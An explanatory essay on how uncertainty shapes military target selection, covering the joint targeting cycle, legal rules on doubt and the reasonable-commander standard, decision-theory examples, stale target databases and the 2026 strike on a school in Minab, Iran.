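# Human judgement under uncertainty in military target selection

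## Target selection and where its uncertainty comes from

Military target selection, which practitioners call targeting, means deciding what an armed force will attack, with which weapon and to what end. The target may be a fuel depot that planners have studied for years or a lorry that a drone crew first saw ten minutes ago. In both cases the people who decide rely on reports, images and intercepted signals that may be incomplete, out of date or planted by the enemy. When they choose wrongly, many civilians can die. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports, for example, that the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren.

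Western forces publish the procedure they intend to follow when selecting targets. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes it at length, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out much the same steps for the alliance. Both are doctrine that prescribes how a staff should work, and they offer little evidence of how well any staff has done so. In American usage, a target is any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against, so a building can be classed as a target well before anyone has established that attacking it would be lawful.

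In an invented example, an armed group has been firing rockets at an airfield, and an informant reports that the group keeps its rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a nearby town.

### The joint targeting cycle

The joint targeting cycle is a six-phase routine that military staffs use to turn their commander's aims into attacks. "Joint" means that land, sea and air forces work under one commander. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs often go back to an earlier one.

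The commander begins the targeting cycle by setting objectives, in this case perhaps to stop the rocket fire on the airfield. The commander also sets priorities, establishes criteria for identifying targets, and names who else may approve them. At this stage, staff also decide how they will judge whether an attack has worked.

Target development comes next, and intelligence analysts do most of it. They first study the system the enemy depends on (the supply route, the stores, the launch crews, the radios that connect them), then turn to single sites. For the warehouse, they open an electronic folder recording where it is, what it does and why it matters. If the risk of getting its function wrong looks high, the commander can ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep vetting optional because vetting every target would overload the analysts needed for the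 hard cases. They add that an agency's answer clarifies the uncertainty, but the commander still bears all of the risk. Operations staff, with a lawyer's advice, then validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when and how a force may fire. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to it. Schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list of places that forces may not attack unless their status changes.

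In phase three, specialists compare the available means. The weapons specialist, or weaponeer, works out how many weapons of a given type would produce the desired effect on the warehouse, and usually offers several solutions in order of effectiveness. Trained analysts also estimate collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects. In phase four, planners match aircraft, munitions and sensors to the targets and brief the commander, who approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list. In phase five, the unit that will carry out the attack plans it in detail, checks again that the target still serves the objective and is at the location recorded in the folder, and attacks.

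The cycle ends with assessment, when analysts ask what the strike physically damaged, whether the target can still perform its function, and how the loss has affected the wider system. They also assess the actual collateral damage, and NATO wants a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties so that later operations cause fewer.

The analyst can explain what the warehouse is and does, and the weaponeer can estimate how a particular bomb would behave against it. The lawyer advises on whether an attack would comply with the law and may ask for more intelligence first. None of them decides whether to attack; NATO makes commanders responsible for targeting and has legal advisers support them. A commander may delegate the authority to approve an attack to subordinates, within limits that can depend on the kind of target or the expected collateral damage.

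### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

If the staff had learned of the warehouse a month ago, they could have taken it through every phase without rushing. This is deliberate targeting, in which staff select and approve targets in advance, with hours to years to prepare. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or change during operations, often within minutes. If a drone crew watching the warehouse sees a lorry loaded with long crates leave at night, the staff work through a shorter sequence inside phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

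Finding means detecting something, such as a lorry, that may meet the commander's criteria. To fix it, operators use their sensors to confirm what the lorry is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long they will have the chance to attack. This step includes positive identification, which is the judgement, to a required degree of certainty, that what the force is about to attack is a lawful target. Tracking means keeping the lorry in view. If it disappears under a bridge and a similar one comes out, the crew may have to fix it again or start from the beginning. The "target" step fits most of the long targeting cycle into a few minutes, including validation, the check against the no-strike list, the collateral damage estimate, the choice of weapon and the approval. During the engagement, someone keeps watching for any change that should stop it. A first assessment of the damage follows.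 An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can perform nearly the whole sequence itself, with much less coordination and a shorter approval.

The two modes overlap. Staff may prepare an attack on an "on-call" target weeks ahead without setting a time, then carry it out through the short sequence when the target appears. Even a fully planned strike goes through the same steps, which staff use to confirm or cancel earlier decisions.

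The effect of haste on quality is harder to determine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same diligence in both modes but accept less detail in dynamic targeting. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Deciding how much is enough takes judgement, and in dynamic targeting someone has to make that judgement under time pressure. Commanders may also accept more risk for certain targets. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a commander in a major campaign who accepts greater danger to civilians in order to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly.

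### The legal principles

The law of armed conflict sets three tests that recur at every stage. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.

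Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm proves excessive. The United States and NATO differ on how much doubt these rules allow.

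### Five uncertainties

A folder entry such as "confirmed rocket store" combines several separate doubts in one phrase. These doubts have different causes, and evidence that removes one may not affect the others.

The first uncertainty is what the target is. Sensors can measure the warehouse's size, its construction and the heat it gives off, but analysts mostly have to infer what people use it for. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that a target's functional characteristics are "often difficult to discern", and they list the enemy's concealment and deception among the conditions an analyst has to consider. In the invented case, the images show long crates arriving after dark. The crates could hold rockets or irrigation pipe, and a farmers' cooperative rented the building last year. Another week of similar pictures would not settle the question. The analyst needs evidence that would differ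 between the two explanations, such as armed guards or an open crate.

Even if the informant did see rockets in the warehouse on Monday, it may be empty by Friday, with no change visible from the air. It may then no longer be a lawful target, because a building's legal status depends on its use. A school can become a military objective if enemy troops occupy it, and may cease to be one if they leave. Validation certifies the target as of the day the board meets. Only a fresh look can reveal later changes, so the final checks before an attack matter even when the original folder was excellent.

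The planner may also not know who is nearby, because the target folder may not list them. A night watchman might sleep in the office, or a family might have moved into the house across the yard since the last survey. The number of people changes by the hour, and a roof hides them from view. Unlike with the first two doubts, the planner can lower the danger without learning more about the building, by choosing a smaller bomb, a different angle of attack or a later hour. But choosing the hour depends on knowing when people come and go, which again requires observation.

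The fourth doubt concerns the weapon and is the easiest to measure. Weaponeers enter the target's size, shape and hardness, and the altitude and angle at which the bomb will arrive, into tested models that predict the probability of damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that these estimates hold only for the conditions assumed, that minor variations can make them wrong, and that they leave out whether the aircraft or missile reaches the target. If the warehouse has a concrete cellar that nobody knew about, the rockets may survive even if the calculation is flawless.

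The effect of destroying the warehouse is also uncertain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a strike can hit the designated target at the designated time and still fail to achieve its objective. The group may have reserves elsewhere or replace the rockets within a week. It may also be short of launchers, in which case losing the rockets won't change its rate of fire. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, such effects are much harder to forecast than blast because predictions from physical laws rest on good models, while predictions about people in conflict lack both accurate models and direct observations. CSET adds that no system can remove all the uncertainty about what an enemy will do next.

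Uncertainty about what a strike will achieve matters legally as well as strategically. Military advantage is part of both the definition of a military objective and the proportionality test, so a commander who overestimates what the strike will achieve also overestimates how much civilian harm it can justify.

Some numbers, again invented, show how the doubts combine. Suppose the staff give an 85 per cent chance that the warehouse held rockets on Monday, an 80 per cent chance that any rockets there on Monday are still there, and a 90 per cent chance that the bomb destroys any that remain. The chance of destroying any rockets is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 61 per cent, although no single estimate was below 80. If losing this store would reduce the rocket fire in only half of such cases, the chance of achieving the objective falls to about 31 per cent. The family across the yard is in danger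 whether or not the rockets are there, and on these figures there is a 32 per cent chance that the bomb lands on a building with no rockets in it.

The arithmetic shows why a staff can be confident at every step and still be wrong fairly often, but commanders do not decide by multiplying in this way. Where a strike may kill civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressly reject basing the decision on a numerical process alone.

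Assessment after a strike resolves some doubts about the strike better than others. A photograph of a collapsed roof shows that the weapon worked, but it may not show whether there were rockets under the roof. A force that counts destroyed buildings as successes will therefore learn much more about its bombs than about the accuracy of its intelligence.

### Where software enters

Two kinds of technology now affect these judgements. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information and may recommend targets, but a person decides whether to attack. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that armed forces have used such tools for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules, for instance to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same output for the same input. Newer ones learn patterns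 from large amounts of data. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does so by comparing what its sensors detect with a target profile, the set of features that its makers or users have chosen to identify a target.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place autonomous weapons only in the execution of the mission. They find that decision support systems have more uses in the targeting cycle, including nominating and ranking targets, helping to choose munitions, tracking a target during the attack and estimating the damage afterwards. They regard the use of these systems to set the commander's objectives as more aspiration than fact. In the warehouse example, software might have flagged the building as a target, estimated how many people live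 around it and suggested the bomb. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, studied the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that they have moved into the core tasks of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. On that view, the word "support" understates their influence, even though a person still gives the order.

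Errors also lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a rocket carrier, it attacks the lorry unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safety depends on whether that person can notice the error and is free to reject the advice.

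The same weapon can fall on either side of the boundary. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. The Patriot's category therefore depends on which mode the commander has ordered the crew to use.

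## How certain a commander must be before attacking

The invented figures for the warehouse give a 68 per cent chance that it still holds rockets when the bomb falls. No treaty sets a percentage that this chance must reach before a commander may attack. The law instead sets out what attackers must do when they have doubts, and leaves much to their judgement.

### The rules on doubt

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship, though lawyers could argue about whether a rented warehouse qualifies. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to contribute effectively to military action, attackers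 must presume that it is not. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection.

No authority or scholar reads articles 50 and 52 literally, according to Voss (2023) in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*. A literal reading would forbid almost every attack, because some doubt nearly always remains. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes two texts in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the required certainty. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC asks for the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, and distinguishes this from the strict standard of a criminal trial. Its 1987 commentary on the Protocol sounds stricter, requiring planners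 to call for more information "even if there is only slight doubt" and, if need be, to order more reconnaissance. The two texts are compatible, because slight doubt obliges a commander to look again, but the commander may still attack if a further look is impossible or leaves only as much doubt as a reasonable person would accept.

A lot then depends on what "feasible" means. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual defines it as a standard of diligence that takes account of competing demands on aircraft and analysts. Its examples of feasible precautions include identifying a target visually from a surveillance aircraft and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals.

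Either precaution might have saved the school at Minab. Rona (2026) writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that outdated intelligence still placed the building inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, although it had become a school years earlier. A visual inspection would have shown a playground, bright murals and a fence between the school and the compound. Rona, a law professor, concludes that the attack almost certainly broke the rule on precautions, which the United States accepts as customary law even though it never joined the Protocol. He does not know whether anyone visually inspected the site, so his conclusion partly assumes that nobody did.

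### The reasonable commander

A court reviewing an attack knows the outcome, which the commander did not know when deciding. Lawyers therefore ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have made the same decision. They often trace this test to a US military tribunal's 1948 judgment of the German general Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg.

In late 1944 Rendulic's army retreated from Finland into northern Norway. To hinder a Soviet pursuit, his troops destroyed practically all the housing, roads and harbours of the province of Finnmark. The pursuit never came on the scale he said he had expected. *The Hostages Trial* (United Nations War Crimes Commission, 1949) reprints the key passages of the judgment. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may not have been militarily necessary. But cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost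 impossible, and Soviet forces had ships and land routes available. The judges felt obliged to assess the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They acquitted him on this charge because he could "honestly conclude" that urgent necessity justified what he did.

The Rendulic case is an awkward basis for a rule. *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Hayashi, 2023) summarises work by historians, lawyers and ethicists who re-examined the case and found that Rendulic probably never thought it necessary to destroy the whole region. The plan came from Josef Terboven, who ran the German occupation of Norway, and reached Rendulic as an order from Hitler. The prosecutors barely challenged Rendulic's account, and the judges largely accepted it without question.

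The rule has survived in a stricter form. Hayashi reads current law as requiring a commander's mistake to be both honest and objectively reasonable. On this reading, a mistake is unreasonable if the commander made it because they failed to check the available information.

The Nuremberg judges had made a similar point about another defendant, Wilhelm List. They held that a commander who receives incomplete reports must demand fuller ones, and cannot plead ignorance that results from his own failure to ask. They were ruling on reprisal killings in occupied territory rather than target selection, but the reasoning carries over, because what a commander knows at the time of an attack depends partly on what the commander tried to find out.

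### Policy standards and the American presumption

Government policy sometimes requires more certainty than the law does. President Obama's 2013 guidance on counter-terrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. In ordinary combat, US forces have more often used a standard of "reasonable certainty". For instance, the rules-of-engagement card that American land forces carried in Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one.

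Near certainty is the stricter phrase, though neither is defined by a percentage. The 2013 guidance also went beyond the law by requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, whereas the law permits some civilian harm if it is not excessive. But a policy is easier to undo than a treaty, and later administrations loosened and tightened the rules for such strikes without any change in the law.

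In July 2023 the Department of Defense changed its reading of the law in its Law of War Manual. The 2016 edition had stated that under customary international law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". Under the 2023 edition, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, on the website Just Security. She also assured commanders that they could still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment.

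The department earlier objected that fighters might exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* quotes its conclusion that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians. Some critics still think so. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) accepts that the change may be well-intended but argues that it could endanger civilians and troops. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, also in Articles of War, a lawyer who has advised commanders raises a more practical difficulty: legal advisers must now tell a commander to presume that a target is civilian, but cannot say how certain the commander must be to overcome that presumption.

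Voss doubts that the 2023 revision changes much. The 2016 edition already prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", and the US Army already presumed civilian status in practice. In 1999, the United States had also ratified a treaty on mines and booby traps that contains the same presumption for objects. Attackers apparently need as much evidence now as they did before 2023. Voss does see a possible psychological effect, because a decision-maker who starts by presuming protection may treat a remaining doubt differently from one who starts with no presumption. How much doubt is acceptable still depends on circumstances that the Manual lists but does not weight: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage.

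The 2023 text appears to remain in force. In August 2026 the Pentagon's web page *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still referred personnel to the Manual, and no later edition seems to have replaced it.

Much of the institutional support for it has gone, however. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that helped to limit civilian harm. The Pentagon's watchdog found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required civilian protection measures, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The department's civilian protection centre lost most of its employees and gave up a database of records while it began building an AI assistant to speed up the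 work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Some of this support may be restored, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

These cuts matter to the legal standard because feasibility depends on resources. If nobody is left to check whether a building has become a school, a commander can more plausibly claim that checking was not feasible. Some military lawyers also want the law to require less. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among lawyers preparing for large-scale war who accept the law of armed conflict but want to interpret it narrowly, to avoid limits they regard as unsustainable in such a war.

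### Putting a number on certainty

If legal advisers cannot say how much certainty is enough, one remedy would be to specify a percentage. The case for doing so is fairly strong. An analyst who writes "probable" may mean 60 per cent, while the commander who reads it thinks of 85. If the analyst gives a number, the commander can see the difference. Numbers also allow a staff's judgements to be checked against results. If a staff was 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred targets, about ten should turn out to be wrong. If thirty do, the staff was overconfident, which nobody could have shown from a hundred files marked "reasonably certain".

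Voss argues that decision-makers cannot in practice attach numbers to these judgements, which rely on intuition and experience, and that nobody can fix the acceptable level of doubt before knowing the situation. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, likewise criticise treating the required certainty as a single threshold. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries more broadly that when staff translate legal and ethical judgements into numerical limits, the calculation may come to replace the reasoning. Software that produces numbers quickly makes this more likely. A fixed threshold, such as 90 per cent, would also tempt staff to report estimates just above it.

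Most of these objections tell against a fixed legal threshold. They are weaker against asking analysts for numerical estimates, and a little decision theory shows why the two proposals differ. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the benefit of a correct attack and L the loss from a wrong one, and count holding fire as zero. The expected value of attacking is pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

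p > L / (B + L)

If L equals B, p must exceed 0.5; if L is nine times B, p must exceed 0.9; and if L is 99 times B, p must exceed 0.99. No single threshold therefore suits every attack. With p at 0.68, attacking the warehouse makes sense only if L is less than about 2.1 times B. A commander who approves the strike on those figures has implicitly accepted that a wrong attack is at most about twice as bad as a correct one is good.

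A commander can often wait instead of attacking or giving up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new image shows armed guards and the staff raise p to 0.92, with L still nine times B. Measured in units of B, attacking now is worth 0.92 − 0.08 × 9, or 0.20, so it passes the test. The commander could instead have a drone watch the building for another hour. The watch has a 90 per cent chance of confirming the rockets if they are there, and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly confirming them if they are not. There is also a 30 per cent chance that the group moves the rockets during that hour, in which case the staff notice and the opportunity is gone.

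If a commander waits and attacks only after confirmation, the expected value is 0.7 × (0.92 × 0.9 − 0.08 × 0.2 × 9), or about 0.48, more than twice the value of attacking at once. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the target exceeds about 71 per cent, although a force under fire must also count the harm it suffers during the hour. Being above the threshold is therefore a poor reason to stop looking, which is much the same idea as the duty to verify.

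The law does not use this formula. The Manual's list of circumstances does resemble it, since the risk to civilians from an error and the military advantage correspond roughly to L and B. But if B were four times L, the formula would allow an attack on a target with only a 21 per cent chance of being lawful. The Manual requires a commander to have "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, however great the military advantage. The formula also measures dead civilians and military gain in the same units, which many people would refuse to do. It leaves out civilians near a lawful target, whom the proportionality rule is meant to protect. And it assumes that p is correct, when the commander's main problem may be that p is wrong.

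### Responsibility for mistakes

An honest but unreasonable mistake can break the law without being a crime. Rona, who helped draft the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court, explains that the drafters deliberately left out failure to take precautions because they thought the standards were too vague for criminal punishment. He argues that such a failure can still be a war crime under American law, which incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule does not list schools, so Rona has to count them as buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity, which a defence lawyer would surely contest.

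Prosecutors might also rely on recklessness, roughly the conscious acceptance of a serious risk. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that several international courts have treated recklessness as sufficient for criminal intent, though not consistently. Convictions for mistaken strikes remain hard to imagine. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 staff and patients, the American military disciplined sixteen service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway, who developed the reform proposals without her journalist co-author, doubts that wider criminal liability would prevent errors caused by faulty systems. She would put more emphasis on states' duty to correct those systems.

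A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. It is responsible for any internationally wrongful act it commits, including one that involves AI, a principle restated in the humanitarian policy journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake is a wrongful act.

On an "objectivist" approach, responsibility depends on what the state did, whatever its officers believed. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic for arguments in this direction. It reports few opinions in favour of letting states plead mistake as a general excuse. The opposing view builds reasonableness into the targeting rules themselves, so it doesn't need a general excuse. Hayashi reports the legal scholar Yasmin Naqvi's summary of this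 view, which is that there was no violation if a commander acted reasonably on the information available, even though the commander was wrong.

Under the objectivist approach, a state that makes a reasonable mistake owes reparation to those it harmed. If such a mistake is not a violation, the bereaved depend on whatever the state chooses to offer. The dispute may not matter much for Minab, because if the attackers failed to take feasible precautions, the United States is responsible on either view. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an article in Just Security's listing on the Law of War Manual, warns against letting the question of individual guilt obscure that responsibility.

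### What a commander must know about a machine adviser

The reasonable commander standard is based on the information available at the time, and some of that information now comes from software. No treaty specifies how well a commander must understand that software. The closest guidance concerns intelligence in general. According to the ICRC's commentary, commanders need not have first-hand knowledge of the target, but they should make "a serious check" of the accuracy of what others tell them. For any piece of intelligence, Voss suggests asking what weaknesses this type of source usually has, how accurate this particular item is and on what grounds, what else could explain it, and what other evidence could support or disprove it.

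These questions apply quite well to software. A reasonable commander would want to know how often the program is wrong in conditions like the present ones, how old its data are and what it cannot detect. The commander need not know how it computes its output, just as few commanders could explain how a radar works. The commander would also want to know whether the supporting evidence is independent. If an analyst looked at the warehouse only because the software had flagged it, and then read ambiguous crates as rockets, the analyst's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A score of 0.92 can be used as p in the formula only if someone has checked that about 92 per cent of targets with that score prove to be lawful.

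The commander also needs to know what the human review consisted of. Dorsey observes that people tend to regard errors in decision-support systems as harmless because they assume a human will correct them. Rona mentions cases where analysts had about twenty seconds to judge a machine-generated target. A commander who knows that a review was this short should give the analyst's approval very little weight.

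The case is less clear when the relevant facts exist but never reach the commander. Suppose testers found that the software often confuses farm stores with weapons stores, but their report stayed in a procurement office. A commander who relied on the software would be honest, and arguably reasonable. Hayashi describes a related argument by the ethicists Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale about drone operators, who can hardly check all the data behind a target. Whether an operator's belief is reasonable may depend on how people higher up the chain of command formed their judgements. By the same reasoning, a force should not be able to make its commanders' mistakes reasonable by keeping test results from them. Because the state had the information even if the commander did not, the case for holding the state responsible would be much stronger than the case against the commander.

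## Building a target file and keeping it current

Commanders rarely see a fixed target themselves. Most of what they know about a barracks or a fuel depot comes from a database record, and the analyst who wrote it may have left the job years ago. Whether a commander's belief about the target is reasonable therefore depends a good deal on how analysts compiled the record and when someone last checked it against the site.

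### From database entry to approved target

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US database of potential targets. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The entry gives a reference number, a location and a code for what the place does. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its contents by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was ten or even twenty years old.

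In an invented example, a target file lists a two-storey block on the edge of a port as a naval barracks, but the navy moved out some years ago and a technical college moved in. An analyst who reopens the file starts from the old code. New satellite images show a long building with a yard, and people crossing the yard at regular hours, which fits a college as well as a barracks. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, leads the analyst to see a barracks. Intercepted radio traffic or a local informant could correct the code, but nobody doubts it, and staff tend to save these scarce sources for sites they are unsure about.

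Next, a specialist measures the coordinates of the aim point on imagery, often to within a few metres. This establishes where the building is but not who is inside. The precision can also mislead readers by making the whole file look thoroughly checked.

Staff then compare the location with the no-strike list, which catches a school or hospital only if somebody has entered it. If every record the force holds describes a college as a barracks, probably nobody has entered it on the list, and finding no match shows only that the force's records agree with one another.

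Vetting by the wider intelligence agencies is the step most likely to catch the mistake, but it is optional, and the vetters may use the same database and image archive. Validation comes too late to help. A lawyer who reads "naval barracks, in use" will advise that the building is a military objective, which would be correct if the file were accurate.

Approved targets can stay on a list for years, so staff revalidate them from time to time. Revalidation can mean checking the site again with recent evidence, or only confirming that the entry is complete and that the target still fits the war plan. The second kind of review gives the record a new date but no new evidence, and the next reader may assume from the date that the information is recent. A simple way to prevent this mistake is to store the date of the last observation separately from the date of the last review, and to show both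 to whoever approves the strike.

### Several reports from one source

Reports from several agencies may all rest on a single source, even though such apparent corroboration would normally reassure a commander. Suppose the informant who reported rockets in the warehouse spoke to a local liaison officer. The officer sent a note to the national intelligence agency, which put the claim in a weekly summary. An allied service read the summary and issued its own report without saying where the claim came from. The analyst building the file now has documents from three organisations that place rockets in the warehouse.

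Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any report arrived the staff would have given the warehouse a one in six chance of holding rockets, or odds of 1 to 5. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely to reach them when the rockets are there as when they are not. Each independent report then triples the odds, so three of them raise the odds to 27 to 5, or about 84 per cent, close to the 85 per cent that the staff gave in the earlier example. If all three documents go back to the same informant, the odds triple only once, to 3 to 5, or about 38 per cent.

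Nobody in that chain lied or was even especially careless. The analyst can avoid the error by tracing each report back to the person or sensor that first observed something, and counting those origins instead of the documents. Sometimes this is impossible because intelligence services hide their sources from one another to protect them. A cautious analyst then assumes that reports making the same claim in the same terms share an origin.

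An old database entry can have the same effect. An image analyst may label a building "barracks" because the database does, and a planner may later cite that label as support for the database entry. The file then contains two statements that rest on the same evidence, which may be fifteen years old.

### How quickly records go out of date

A record can also be accurate when an analyst writes it and become wrong later because the site has changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a database correctly describes 1,000 fixed sites and that 2 per cent of sites change use each year. The chance that a site has kept its use for n years is 0.98 to the power n. If nobody updates the records, about 96 will be wrong after five years, 183 after ten and 332 after twenty.

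Not all of these errors would endanger civilians. A barracks that becomes an ammunition store is still a military objective, and a few sites will return to their earlier use. The rate of change also differs widely between kinds of site. A missile silo is very unlikely to become a school, while a plain office block or a rented warehouse can have a new occupant within a week. If half the sites change at 0.5 per cent a year and the other half at 3.5 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent, but after ten years about 150 of the 174 wrong records are in the faster-changing half. A staff with little time would therefore do well to check old records of ordinary buildings first.

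By the same arithmetic, even mediocre routine checks greatly reduce errors. Suppose reviewers look at every site once a year and notice only half of the records that have become wrong. The error rate then settles at about 39 in 1,000 just before each review and 20 in 1,000 just after it, compared with 183 in 1,000 for a list that nobody has checked in ten years. A review that only renews the date leaves the figure at 183, even if several officers sign it.

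These sums assume that reviewers miss errors at random. In practice, whatever misled one reviewer, such as the old code or the shape of the roof, may well mislead the next, so a few errors could remain after every review.

### The school at Minab

The bombing of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, involved most of these weaknesses. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. Brumfiel (2026) reports that a clinic on the same site got its own wall in 2022 or 2023.

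American databases still listed the site as a military facility, although its change to a school was no secret. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the murals and playground Rona mentions were already visible in a satellite image from 2018. The school appeared on Google Maps. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that it also had a business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils.

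One American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder, relaying the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) made the same complaint in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, writing that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target and what happens after they report one. Kaine relied partly on press reports, so his letter is weak as separate confirmation. His questions are still good ones, because an analyst's doubt has little value if planners never see it.

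The imagery was seven years old, according to the *New York Times* as cited by The Decoder. Some of the records were more than ten years old, according to CNN's sources as cited in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*. These reports could both be right, because the written description of a site can be older than the picture filed with it. If so, a shortage of recent pictures cannot be the whole explanation. A seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, when the fence and the playground were already there, so someone who asked what the building was for, without assuming the answer, might have recognised a school even in the old picture.

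The most serious allegation concerns the weeks before the war. CNN reported on 7 July that automated alerts in the targeting databases had marked records of Iranian sites as years out of date. The intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). A target needed a senior officer's approval to go on the strike list, and senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency", saying the commanders did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Reed, The New Arab and Harici all repeat this account, but they rely on the same three unnamed CNN sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to comment because the investigation was still open.

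Analysts had thousands of records to update and had to choose an order. Harici reports that they began with moving targets the force was likely to strike early and sites that directly threatened American troops. Fixed facilities had lower priority, and nobody got to the record for the base beside the school.

Ranking records by the threat each target poses to one's own side puts ordinary fixed buildings last, although these are the sites where an old record is most likely to lead to civilian deaths. A strike based on old information about a mobile missile launcher will often hit an empty field, but a building is still standing at its old coordinates, so the strike hits whoever has moved in. There is still a case for putting launchers first, because a launcher may kill troops on the first day and its last known position is useless within hours.

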